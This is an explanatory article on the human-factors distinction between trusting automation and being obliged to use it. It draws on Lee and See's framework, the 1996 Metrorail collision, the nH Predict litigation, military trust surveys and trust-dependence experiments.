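# Compliance without trust: when operators must use automation they do not trust

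## What do trust, reliance and compliance mean?

Trust in automation is a subject within human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In the 1970s the engineer Thomas Sheridan argued that trust might affect how people deal with automation much as it affects how they deal with one another. Most later research has built on this idea, holding that operators rely on machines they trust and reject those they do not. This account fits people who can choose whether to use a system, but a rule, an order, a target or the equipment itself obliges many pilots, clinicians, caseworkers and soldiers to use it.

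In an invented example, Ruth dispatches ambulances in a town divided by a river. New software picks the vehicle for each call by road distance but does not account for the lifting bridge, which closes the road whenever a boat passes. Ruth has seen crews wait at the barrier while a free ambulance stood on the patient's side, so she does not trust the software on evenings when the river is busy. Her employer requires dispatchers to send the vehicle the software names unless a supervisor enters a code, and the supervisor goes home at six. At half past seven, with the bridge up, Ruth sends the ambulance the software names, from the far side of the river. At the next desk Daniel, who thinks the software is excellent, also sends the vehicle it names for his own call. The dispatch log records both decisions in the same way.

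### Trust as willingness and trust as attitude

Researchers draw on two main definitions of trust. In 1995 Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who studied trust inside organisations, defined it as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". People who trust in this sense are willing because they expect the other party to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control that party. Trust in this sense is an intention. Ruth is vulnerable to the software because she is held responsible when an ambulance is late, but nobody asked whether she was willing to be vulnerable.

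In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See treated trust as an attitude that comes before intention and behaviour. They defined it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. This definition works better where use is compulsory, because a person can hold an attitude without being free to act on it. Lee and See also found writers who define trust as a behaviour, or as the state of vulnerability that a behaviour brings about. By those definitions Ruth trusts the software every evening, which is hard to accept. Lee and See objected to treating trust as an intention or a behaviour because researchers would then confuse its effects with those of workload, awareness of the situation or an operator's self-confidence. Researchers could also confuse the effects of trust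 with those of an obligation to use the automation.

*Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) combines the two main definitions of trust in a single model. A person weighs trust as an attitude against perceived risk, and the result is trust as an intention. In the paper's example, a driver says she trusts her navigation system to find the best route at rush hour but then stays on her usual road. Because she is free to choose her route, her choice is evidence about her trust in the system.

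The model is hard to apply when operators are penalized for refusing to use the system. Wisniewski and colleagues include in "perceived risk" all attitudes about gains and losses that do not involve the system, and a reprimand looks like such a loss. On this reading, Ruth would count as trusting the system if the threat were severe enough. But they also offer a remedy, writing that use is a reliable measure of trust only when researchers control for outside factors that come between intention and use. They mention workload and configuration errors, and obligation should be included too.

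### From belief to behaviour

Lee and See distinguish the terms using a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions and intentions to behaviour. Ruth's case can illustrate each step.

Ruth's belief that the software ignores the bridge comes from what she has seen and what colleagues have told her. Her attitude, an evaluation of that belief, is low trust, and it involves feeling as well as calculation. Trust then helps form an intention, along with other considerations such as workload, the effort of engaging the automation, perceived risk and confidence in one's own skill. Ruth knows the town well, so she would pick the vehicle herself if she were free to. Finally, the intention becomes behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Lee and See place time constraints and configuration errors at this step. An operator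 may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but lack the time to switch it on.

In Lee and See's example, a constraint stops a willing operator from relying on the machine. Obligation acts at the same point in the chain, but it makes Ruth rely on software she is unwilling to use. Reliance is the behaviour of letting a system do or decide something, and Ruth does this in full. The earlier steps in the chain are unchanged, so she still believes that the software ignores the bridge and still distrusts it.

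Ruth does form an intention, since she presses the key on purpose. Equipment without a manual setting fixes the behaviour whatever the operator intends, but a rule with a penalty influences the operator's decision. Ruth would rather send the far ambulance than be held accountable for breaking the rule. Ajzen and Fishbein's theory allows for this, because it holds that both attitudes and social pressure contribute to intentions.

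The objection is a good reason to reserve "willingness to rely" for an intention that a person forms with discretion, meaning the real freedom to decline, adjust or override a system without penalty. Ruth lacks this discretion, so her intention to obey the rule is not a willingness to rely on the software. Whether the obligation works through the equipment or through her fear of a reprimand, it does not depend on her attitude to the software or change it.

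The attitude may still change later. Lee and See describe a loop in which relying on automation lets operators watch it work, and what they see raises or lowers their trust. When automation carries out actions, as a pump controller does, operators can observe its behaviour only while they are relying on it. An operator who is free to switch off a bad controller may therefore never discover that the manufacturer has repaired it. Ruth has to keep using the software, so she will notice within days if someone adds the bridge timetable to it. Otherwise, each evening will give her another reason to distrust it.

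Lee and See wrote that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". They added that it tends to matter less in stable organisations that run on hierarchy and procedure, because these reduce uncertainty in how people deal with one another. Trust becomes important where it can replace supervision and fixed protocols. They saw workplaces moving away from procedure and expected trust to matter more as a result.

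Their point about procedures applies only partly to Ruth. The rule removes nearly all uncertainty about what she will do, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about whether the ambulance will arrive in time. A manager may therefore learn very little from her trust about what she will type next, but still learn something accurate about the software. How rules, targets and equipment come to control what operators do is a separate question from how that control affects the chain.

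### Which word describes forced use?

Seven years before Lee and See's review, Parasuraman and Riley had set out a vocabulary for how people and automation go wrong together, in *Humans and Automation* (1997). It has four terms:

- **Use** is the "voluntary activation or disengagement of automation by human operators".
- **Misuse** is overreliance, which can lead operators to monitor badly or to make biased decisions.
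- **Disuse** is neglect or underuse of automation, and false alarms are a common cause.
- **Abuse** is the automation of functions by designers, and its introduction by managers, without due regard for the consequences for human performance.

None of the first three terms fits Ruth. Her reliance is not use, because it is not voluntary, and it is not disuse, because she follows the software on every call. Misuse looks closer, because she relies on the software when she should not. But this literature treats overreliance as a fault in the operator's judgement or attention, and Lee and See describe misuse as something people do "inadvertently", whereas Ruth knows exactly what is going wrong as it happens.

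Abuse comes closest to compliance without trust, as one accident shows. On the night of 6 January 1996, in snow, a Washington Metrorail train ran past the platform at Shady Grove, Maryland, and struck an unoccupied train standing about 470 feet beyond it. The train's operator died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the evening in *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996). Since the previous November, a notice had forbidden controllers to let train operators drive manually except in an emergency. When trains began to overrun platforms on slippery rails, the controller who set train speeds said he asked several times for permission to allow manual driving, and that his superintendent refused each time. The superintendent did not recall the requests but said he would have refused them, because those were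 his instructions.

The train then stopped one car beyond the platform at Rockville, lost its assigned speed setting, and left for Shady Grove with a limit of 75 miles an hour instead of 59. Its operator reported by radio that he had reached 75. The controller on the radio did not order him to take over, and told investigators that he had not felt he had an emergency in which he could overrule the system and "put my job on the line".

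The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1996), a letter to the transit authority, describes a clear example of acting "without due regard". It attributed the probable cause to the authority's management and board. Managers had made automatic operation standard in all weather without fully understanding the train control system. They had not let staff use their own experience and judgement, and they had not enforced a ban on parking standby trains on the incoming track. They had also bypassed their own procedure for changing rules, so the new policy missed the scrutiny that other departments might have given it.

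The accident is a less clear example of distrust. The controller who asked for manual driving clearly doubted the automatic system in those conditions. His colleague on the radio was worried by the speed, but he also said that when the operator reported slowing down, he felt the system was doing its job. Nobody can know what the operator thought. All three men had to use the system, whether or not they trusted it.

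The term "abuse" can therefore describe managers forcing controllers to use a poor system, but it doesn't describe the controllers' own conduct. Whether it applies also depends on how much care the managers took. Suppose a hospital required nurses to use a dose checker after long trials and full consultation. A nurse who distrusted the checker would still have to use it, so she would be in Ruth's position even though no abuse had occurred.

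Required compliance means using a system, or following its output, because a rule, order, target or technical constraint demands it. It doesn't show whether the system is good or what the operator thinks of it. From here on, "compliance" on its own means required compliance.

### Calibration

Whether Ruth is right to distrust the software depends on how good it is. Lee and See call the match between a person's trust and a system's capabilities "calibration". Suppose the software names the quickest ambulance on 95 calls in 100 while the bridge is open to traffic, and on 60 while the bridge is closed. Daniel always expects 95, so when the bridge is closed he trusts the software beyond its capabilities, which Lee and See would call overtrust. A third dispatcher, after one bad experience with the software, always expects 60. For most of the day, while the bridge is open, she trusts the software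 less than its performance warrants.

Ruth expects 95 with the bridge open and 60 with it closed. Her trust is well calibrated. It also has what Lee and See call temporal specificity, because it follows changes in the software's capability from one hour to the next. Lee and See use "distrust" for trust that falls below a system's capabilities, so distrust in their sense is always an error. But in ordinary speech, and in Ruth's case, distrust means low trust, which is correct when the system is poor.

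In Lee and See's scheme, calibrated trust leads to appropriate use. But trust can only affect use if the operator has discretion. With the bridge closed, Ruth and Daniel each send a slower ambulance on 40 calls in 100, although Ruth has judged the software correctly and Daniel has not. Much work on automation is trust-based design, which uses displays, explanations and training to adjust operators' trust in the expectation that their reliance will follow. A warning about the bridge on Daniel's screen could bring his estimate down to 60, but no ambulance would arrive sooner unless the rule let him act on the warning, for example by radioing the crew to take another road.

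### Compliance with a rule and compliance with an alarm

Research on warnings uses "compliance" in a narrower sense. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system, compliance and reliance. Calling them "alarm compliance" and "alarm reliance" prevents confusion with the broader terms.

Alarm compliance means acting when the system signals a problem, and alarm reliance means refraining from action while the system is silent. For example, a light aircraft might have a lamp that warns of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. A pilot who switches on the carburettor heat when the lamp comes on is complying with it. If the lamp stays dark and the pilot leaves the heat off and does not look for ice, the pilot is relying on it. A person can do one without the other. Lee and See report Meyer's 2001 finding that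 people were more cautious with automation that signals a hazard than with automation that confirms normal operation.

Both terms describe how the pilot's actions follow the state of the lamp, but not why. She may switch on the heat because she believes the lamp's warning, or because her flying school's manual requires heat whenever the lamp lights. In the second case, her action is both alarm compliance and required compliance. Alarm reliance can be compulsory too, for example if a factory forbids staff to open a machine for inspection unless an alarm has sounded. Compliance can also occur without an alarm, as when Ruth complies forty times a shift with software that has none.

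The difference matters most when a system works badly. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms. If a lamp keeps lighting for no reason, a pilot who is free to ignore it probably will, and her alarm compliance will fall along with her trust. Under the flying school's rule, she may keep switching on the heat after she has stopped trusting the lamp. High compliance in a warning experiment is therefore evidence about required compliance only if the experimenters removed the participants' freedom to ignore the signal.

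### Trust and freedom together

Trust and discretion can vary separately, which gives four combinations, though real jobs often fall between full discretion and none. Before six o'clock, Ruth has a little discretion because she can telephone her supervisor for a code, but this takes time and may lose her some goodwill. When people are free to decline a system, those who trust it behave differently from those who don't, so their conduct offers some evidence of their attitudes. If they must use it, both groups can behave identically. Daniel would follow the software even without a rule, but an observer can't tell this from the log while the rule is in force.

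| | Free to decline | Obliged to use |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusts the system** | A translator lets a program produce her first drafts because she finds them good. She could work without it. | Daniel sends the ambulance that the software names. He would do so without the rule. |
| **Distrusts the system** | A bookkeeper finds repeated errors in the automatic sorting of invoices, switches it off and sorts them by hand. | Ruth sends the ambulance that the software names. With the bridge closed, she would choose another. |

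## How does the use of automation become compulsory?

Ruth has to follow the dispatch software because her employer made a rule. Other operators lose their discretion because their equipment has no off switch, because an officer gives an order, or because managers compare their work with the machine's output. Some lose it even though nobody has told them to use the automation. The source of the obligation determines who can lift it and what an operator risks by refusing.

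### Sources of obligation

Operators have the least choice when the equipment itself enforces the use of automation. If Ruth's employer bought a version of the software that radioed the crews itself, she could not send a different ambulance however strongly she objected, and the employer would need no penalty to stop her. An employer can also make automation compulsory without changing the software, by removing the alternative. If a dispatch room throws out its wall map and stops teaching new staff the streets, dispatchers may still be able to turn the software off, but they will have no other method to fall back on.

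An operator can still physically refuse to use automation that a law or operating rule requires. When a rule contains an exception, as Metrorail's ban on manual driving did for emergencies, the operator has to judge whether the situation qualifies. The exception does little to help someone who expects to be punished for misreading it, like the Metrorail controller who feared for his job. A supervisor can waive some rules, as Ruth's can by entering a code, but cannot suspend a statute.

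A superior gives a military order to particular people at a particular time, so a commander can impose or lift the obligation within minutes. Refusing a lawful order is an offence even if the refusal does no harm.

A target limits how often operators can overrule the software in total, but leaves each single decision open. Suppose Ruth's employer dropped the rule about codes and asked dispatchers to agree with the software on 95 calls in 100, which is how often it names the quickest ambulance while the bridge is open to traffic. Ruth handles forty calls a shift, so she could overrule it twice. On an evening when the bridge was closed for half her calls, the software would name a slower ambulance about nine times, and she would have to choose which two of those patients got a quicker one. Whether she has to meet the target depends on what happens to dispatchers who miss it. She can ignore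 it if her manager only mentions the figure at a yearly meeting, but it is close to a rule if he dismisses people over it.

Workload can force an operator to use automation even if no one intends it to. Suppose Ruth has five minutes for each call, spends four of them taking details, and would need three more to choose a vehicle from the map. Even if her employer abolished the rule, she would still press the key. A shortage of time can also have the opposite effect and keep operators from switching automation on.

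Lack of time and convenience are different reasons for relying on automation, though they are easy to confuse. *Trust equals less death* (Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard, 2024), a study of trust in British defence and security, quotes a human factors engineer who said that for someone tired and overloaded "it's just quite nice to go with it". But a tired operator who has time to check the output still has discretion, even if she seldom uses it.

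### Degrees of obligation

Obligations to use automation also vary in strictness. An employer may require only that a system stay on, or may require staff to follow all its recommendations. Two common arrangements fall between these.

| What the operator must do | What the operator may still decide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the system switched on | Whether to act on its output | A delivery firm forbids drivers to switch off the lane warning in their vans. |
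| Consult the output | What to do after reading it | A hospital makes nurses run every dose through a checker but leaves the dose to them. |
| Justify any departure | Whether a departure is worth the trouble | Before six o'clock, Ruth can telephone her supervisor and ask for a code. |
| Follow the output | Nothing, apart from stated exceptions | After six o'clock, Ruth has nobody to ask. |

Metrorail's controllers had to follow the system's output. The system drove the train itself, so once managers had ruled out manual driving, keeping it switched on meant following it. The flying school's pilot must also follow the output, but only when the carburettor lamp lights. Airline pilots are in a similar position when a collision-avoidance system issues an instruction to climb or descend.

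"Justify" rules vary in how much freedom they leave operators. A nurse who types a reason into a box after the event has more freedom than Ruth, who needs permission beforehand. A rule can also work differently in practice from how it is written. Ruth's written rule is the same all day, but in practice it changes from "justify" to "follow" when her supervisor goes home. An employer can produce the same change by rejecting most of the reasons that staff give, or by requiring so much paperwork that they have no time to complete it. The wording of a policy is therefore weak evidence of how much discretion people have under it, and what happened to the last person who departed from the output is better evidence.

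### The nH Predict case

The two sides in the dispute over nH Predict, an American forecasting tool, place it at different points on this scale. Its maker, naviHealth, manages nursing-home stays for Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for people over 65. The tool uses data on past patients to estimate, among other things, how many days a patient will need in a nursing home after leaving hospital. A subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth in 2020. According to *Attack of the Medicare Machines*, by KFF Health News, staff had until then treated the estimate as a first guess and added their own judgement, but the new owners told them they were no longer really making the decisions.

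The reported margin comes from an investigation by STAT, a health news outlet. *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), from the Association of Health Care Journalists, recounts that naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3 per cent of the days the algorithm projected, and later narrowed this to 1 per cent. The target made no allowance for differences in patients' health. The series' entry for the Online Journalism Awards, *Denied by AI*, adds that employees risked dismissal if they did not keep almost exactly to the predictions. Both accounts rely on STAT's reporting, so they do not confirm each other.

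One patient in the series, Walter, had a predicted stay of 16.6 days. Three per cent of that is twelve hours, and 1 per cent is four. Nobody can judge a recovery to within four hours, so a target that applied to each patient would amount to an order to follow the prediction.

But the awards entry describes an overall target, which applies to the average stay rather than to each patient. Suppose a member of staff has twenty patients with predicted stays of 17 days each, or 340 days in all. A margin of 3 per cent allows about ten extra days across the group, and a margin of 1 per cent allows about three. If one patient needs another week, that fits within the 3 per cent margin. With a 1 per cent margin, the other patients' stays must be cut by about four days in total. Staff would keep some discretion over each patient, but they could use it to extend one patient's stay only by shortening others.

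UnitedHealth Group denies that nH Predict decides who gets care. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes it as a support tool that helps staff and families plan for a patient's discharge. naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, including nurses and physical therapists. Those who oversee nursing-home stays use the tool to help choose when to review whether a patient still needs to be there, although the company says they set the date using their clinical judgement. Coordinators can approve further care, but only the medical directors, about 122 doctors, can refuse it. The company says these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool. In *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, Becker's reports that a spokesperson for Optum, another part of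 UnitedHealth, called the tool a guide and said the lawsuit over it had no merit.

This reply is about who refuses care, so it could be true even if staff also had a target to meet. A coordinator who cannot refuse care can still refer a patient to a doctor instead of approving another week, and she has reason to if her appraisal depends on the length of stay. The review date also determines when someone first asks whether the stay should end, and the Association of Health Care Journalists reports that the company gave coordinators directions about the timing of their reviews.

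The same account describes doctors deferring to the algorithm when employees argued that patients needed more time, which casts doubt on the doctors' independence. In Walter's case, the STAT reporters Ross and Herman found that a medical director had cited the prediction of 16.6 days when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. Her insurer denied payment two days later. The director may have cited the prediction without relying on it, and Walter's insurer was not UnitedHealth, but the prediction had evidently reached the people who were supposed to decide without it.

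The company says coordinators have to do no more than consult the output, but employees say coordinators went from consulting it to nearly following it. A new target could have that effect without any change to the software.

Patients and their families have been suing UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota since November 2023. The Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) alleges that the companies did not let employees deviate from the tool's recommendations, and disciplined or dismissed those who did. It also cites a rise in refusals. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that UnitedHealth's insurance arm refused 10.9 per cent of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7 per cent in 2022.

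That rise is poor evidence of the target's effect. The Senate figures cover requests for advance approval, but the target applied to stays already under way. The insurer was also automating other parts of the process in those years, and UnitedHealth Group points out that the subcommittee looked at several tools besides nH Predict.

Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the breach-of-contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents state that clinical staff and physicians make decisions about care, and the court must determine whether the company complied with this. The plaintiffs argue that the company did not, because it made employees follow the tool instead of using their own clinical judgement.

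UnitedHealth argued that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators do not refuse coverage. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota disagreed. Its *Order* (2026) of 9 March required the company to hand over documents, going back to November 2017, on how coordinators and medical directors were evaluated, paid and disciplined. These documents may show what happened to staff who exceeded the margin. The court did not decide whether the tool determined coverage.

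The employees' account remains an allegation, because the case is still far from trial. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, magistrate judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class-action status and set the date for trial readiness at about 6 December 2027. In August 2026 the plaintiffs were opposing UnitedHealth's request to add a late defence (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave*, 2026).

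### Military orders and willingness to use

Managers at naviHealth and their critics agree that clinicians should use their own judgement, but armed forces expect obedience. A soldier who says she is willing to use a system may therefore mean that she will use it if her commander orders her to, which is evidence of her obedience. She may mean that when she enlisted she accepted whatever equipment her superiors would issue. Or she may mean that she would choose the system if her commander left the choice to her. Only this last meaning is willingness to rely, and to learn about it an interviewer has to ask about a choice the soldier may never have.

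Orders can impose any degree of obligation. A commander may tell a patrol to keep a sensor running, consult it before moving, or fire on whatever it marks. The commander may also let subordinates overrule the sensor. One army reservist told Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard that a trustworthy system should come with the option to override it.

An order to use a system may also affect how much the operator trusts it. A former front-line airman who had become an engineer and regulator told the same researchers, "I trust something because I'm told to." They classed this as absolute trust, meaning complete and unquestioned. He might have been describing obedience, or the order might have given him evidence, since a superior who tells a crew to use a system presumably knows that engineers have tested it. The second explanation fits his other answers better, because he also said his trust depended on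 a system being safe, available and secure, and on it responding the same way each time to the same input. His trust seems to be real and to rest partly on the institution behind the order.

Attitudes in the study varied with people's place in the hierarchy. Those in less senior positions, mostly in land forces, tended to trust the systems without question. Pilots and others with more control over their work trusted a system as far as they could understand it and take over from it. An army major said it was easy to discard the technology if an autonomous vehicle let him down. He may be able to do that, but the soldiers under him probably cannot, and he said they generally understood little about how such systems worked. The pattern by rank rests on only a few people, because the study consists of ten interviews and at least half of the participants designed, studied or managed these systems.

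Larger surveys exist, but they mostly sample future commanders. For *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) surveyed officers in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the American forces draw their generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of an imaginary AI-enhanced military technology in a war against a comparably strong enemy, and rated their trust in partnering with it from "strongly distrust" to "strongly trust". Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the technology, including its purpose, precision and degree of human supervision. Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, producing more than 800 ratings.

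The officers were often sceptical. They trusted a machine much less when it carried out lethal strikes without human supervision. They trusted it more when it was precise, protected civilians and their own forces, and contributed to the mission. Their trust also rose when its use complied with international law, even if they had read that China or Russia was adopting similar systems. One officer wanted precision above 95 per cent from any strike system that had no human to hold accountable.

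In November 2023 Lushenko asked nearly 500 officer cadets similar questions. They trusted the technologies more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept one that misidentified targets, particularly when it contributed most to the mission.

Neither group represents the American forces as a whole, and Lushenko says the war-college officers were a convenience sample. He also treats trust in a machine and willingness to partner with it as almost the same thing. This matters little for the senior officers, because they will have a say in which systems their forces adopt. Their answers are much weaker evidence about a sergeant who has to operate whatever they choose.

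Lushenko notes that the chain of command does not guarantee trust. He argues that distrust still matters because new equipment can fall short of expectations when its users doubt it, for example if they take longer to approve targets. Distrust can have this effect only if the order to use the equipment still leaves approval to a person.

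## Does using a system show that operators trust it?

The dispatch log records the same choice for Ruth and Daniel, although only Daniel trusts the software. Trust-based design grew out of experiments in which people's use of a machine did reflect their trust in it, because anyone who distrusted the machine could switch it off and do the work by hand.

### The pasteurisation plants

In 1992, John Lee and the psychologist Neville Moray published one of the best-known experiments on trust in automation. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could set each of its two pumps and its heater to automatic or manual control. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), participants completed ten training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. On trials 26 and 40, Lee and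 Moray made a pump respond inaccurately. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault.

In 1996 Muir and Moray reported two experiments with a similar plant. Operators used the automation they trusted and switched to manual control when they distrusted it. They also watched trusted automation less. Their trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence reduced it, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to its other functions, but not to independent components.

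Researchers took from this work the rule that an operator leaves the pump on automatic when her trust in it exceeds her self-confidence in running it by hand, and takes over when her self-confidence is greater. Lee (1992) tested this rule in further experiments with the plant for a doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, and he and Moray published an article under the same title in 1994. A statistical model that combined trust and self-confidence with each operator's standing bias towards automatic or manual control accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in use of the three controllers. Some of that fit came from the biases, and some may reflect habit, since a time-series model can predict each trial partly from the ones before it.

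These participants were free to control the pumps manually. If Lee and Moray had removed the manual setting, a faulty pump would presumably still have lowered participants' trust on trial 26. But the plant's records would have shown automatic control on all 60 trials, and a researcher with only those records could not have detected the drop in trust.

The rule has since held in a larger experiment. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, asked 155 students to dispatch trucks in a simulated warehouse while matching package codes. An alert told them when a truck was full, but it made two mistakes in every 15 trucks. After working both with and without the alert, students chose whether to have it on for the next block. Those whose trust was high relative to their self-confidence chose it more often. Making the code-matching harder did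 not significantly change their choices. They chose the alert 60 per cent of the time at one level of difficulty and 55 per cent at the other.

In this rule, self-confidence means operators' belief in their own skill, which may be wrong. Students dispatched 63 per cent of trucks on time in the easy condition and 57 per cent in the hard one, but rated their self-confidence about the same in both. Patton asked about trust only after students had chosen, to avoid influencing the choice. Some students may have then adjusted their ratings to fit their choice.

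### How weak the link is

Many researchers have treated use as a measure of trust. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the evidence for doing so by comparing people's stated trust in automation with their dependence on it. Dependence here is close to reliance, because it includes both turning a system on and following its advice. On average, the correlation between trust and dependence across people was quite low.

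Patton's dissertation, which reviews the same question, lists 25 correlations between trust and dependence, ranging from −.23 to .71, with an average of .15. A correlation of 1 would mean that use rises in perfect step with trust, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. Squaring the average shows that about 2 per cent of the variation in people's use goes with their trust.

The correlations from the plant experiments fall at both ends of the range. Muir and Moray reported the highest, .71, but also one of −.16, each based on six people. Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment produced three correlations from 18 people, all slightly negative. Samples this small cannot establish much about differences between people. Other results from the plant experiments may also be unreliable. Muir and Moray found that trust is based first on faith in the machine and only later on its dependability and predictability.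 Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the procedure with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021) and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust.

The low average is consistent with Lee's rule, because his model followed each operator from trial to trial, whereas Patton's correlations compare different people. Suppose Anna rates her trust in an automatic pump at 4 on its bad days and 6 on its good days, and rates her own skill at 5. Ben rates his trust at 7 and 9 and his own skill at 8. Both follow the rule, so each uses the pump on good days and takes over on bad ones. But an observer who sees Anna on a good day and Ben on a bad one would find Anna using the pump with a trust of 6 and Ben refusing it with a trust of 7. To infer trust from use, the observer would need to know how confident each of them was in their own skill, or watch the same person for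 some time.

The average has other limitations. Short questionnaires measure trust imprecisely, which pulls correlations towards zero. Patton could include only papers that reported both trust and dependence, and at least one of those gave a figure for its significant result but not for its non-significant one. The experiments also used very different tasks. Still, the average correlation would have to be several times higher before anyone could sensibly infer one person's trust in a system from her use of it.

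Patton and Wickens found in experiments that when a machine became more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. A manager who judged an upgrade by how much use of the system increased would therefore tend to underestimate how much staff's trust in it had grown.

Where people look may be better evidence of trust than whether they use a system, because an employer who dictates which ambulance Ruth sends usually lets her decide how often to glance at the bridge. Patton found an average correlation of −.31 between trust and visual monitoring, so people who trusted a system more tended to watch it less. That average comes from only two studies with 41 participants in total, and trust accounts for only about 10 per cent of the variation in monitoring.

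### Army aviators

Even when professionals can choose whether to use automation, their use may not match the trust they report. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, a study for the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 active-duty Army aviators who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours. Each aviator completed four computer trials of about five minutes each, doing four tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and answering communications.

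Aviators could start the automation themselves at any time, for any task, which the report calls delegation. They could also accept a prompt that appeared when their performance slipped. The report calls this compliance, but no rule obliged them to accept, so "prompted use" is a better name here. The automation was about 70 per cent accurate in two trials and 90 per cent in the other two. Before the trials, aviators answered six questions about their general readiness to trust automation. After each trial they completed a 12-item checklist about their trust in the system they had just used.

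Aviators who were more inclined to trust automation in general also reported more trust in this system. But neither measure predicted how long they kept the automation on, whether they delegated a task or whether they accepted a prompt. Ranes and colleagues call this a "belief-behavior gap". Delegation depended much more on the task. Across the 68 combinations of aviator and trial, aviators delegated resource management 59 times and tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24 times. They accepted prompts more often when they reported a heavier workload.

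Trust and use may be more closely related than Patton's results suggest. With 17 people, a correlation has to reach about .48 to be statistically significant, so an effect of the size Patton found would almost certainly go undetected. The aviators also used the automation about equally at both levels of accuracy, perhaps because both seemed good enough. And they had little to lose in a five-minute simulation, so they may not have needed much trust to hand over a task. The study is sound evidence that a trust questionnaire poorly predicts what a busy pilot will do in the next few minutes, but much weaker evidence that trust makes no difference.

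Ranes and colleagues recommend developing trust measures that "capture behavior rather than belief", but their own result makes this hard to accept. If aviators' use of automation did not follow their beliefs about it, a measure of use would record something other than those beliefs. The report lists behaviours that the laboratory recommends as indicators of trust, such as using the automation's recommendations and not trying to override it even when it makes mistakes. Ruth does both on every call after six o'clock, so by these indicators she trusts the software completely.

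### When employers require office systems

Researchers who study office software have compared voluntary and mandatory use more directly. They mostly use the technology acceptance model, in which people intend to use a system if they find it useful and easy to use. Like trust, perceived usefulness is a judgement about whether the system will help, though the two are not the same.

Venkatesh and Davis (2000), in *A Theoretical Extension of the Technology Acceptance Model*, extended the model to include social pressure, meaning a person's belief that people who matter to her think she should use the system. They followed 156 employees at four organisations, each introducing a different system. Use was voluntary at two of the organisations and mandatory at the other two. The researchers questioned staff before the system arrived, then one month and three months afterwards.

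With usefulness and ease of use accounted for, social pressure had a direct effect on intentions where use was mandatory but not where it was voluntary. Employees could therefore intend to use a system partly because others expected them to, and not only because of what they thought of it. Ruth's employer acts on the chain from belief to behaviour at this step, where she forms an intention to use the system.

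The direct effect faded by the third month, after staff had gained experience with the systems. The obligation could still have been in force, because Venkatesh and Davis measured the association between differences in perceived pressure and differences in intention, which can fall to zero while everyone remains under the same rule.

Brown and colleagues (2002), in *Do I really have to?*, studied bank employees whose employer required them to use a new computer system. Researchers had mostly tested the standard acceptance model on people who chose to use a system. Brown and colleagues found that the relationships between the model's variables were different when use was mandatory. A bank could therefore be wrong to assume that employees who use a new system like it, or that improving their opinion of it will make them use it more.

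Neither study measured trust in a machine that could cause an accident, and an employee who dislikes a banking program faces a different problem from a dispatcher who expects an ambulance to be late. But according to Patton's dissertation, the psychologists Hoff and Bashir proposed something similar about automation in a 2015 review: trust and reliance are less closely related when operators have less freedom to decide.

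### A model of pressure

A simple model shows how quickly pressure can hide distrust. It is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any experiment. Let T be an operator's trust in a system, S her confidence in doing the task herself, and m the pressure on her to use the system. The probability that she uses it is

P(use) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(T − S + m)))

The formula converts any value of T − S + m, which is trust minus self-confidence plus pressure, into the probability that the operator uses the system. If the value is zero, she is equally likely to use the system or not. The units are arbitrary and do not correspond to points on a questionnaire.

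Without pressure, the model is a probabilistic version of Lee's rule. An operator whose trust exceeds her self-confidence by 2 uses the system 88 per cent of the time, and one whose trust falls short by 2 uses it 12 per cent of the time. Now suppose their employer adds pressure of 5.

| | Trust exceeds self-confidence (T − S = +2) | Self-confidence exceeds trust (T − S = −2) |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure (m = 0) | 88% | 12% |
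| Strong pressure (m = 5) | 99.9% | 95% |

Neither operator has changed her mind, but a gap of 76 percentage points has shrunk to about 5.

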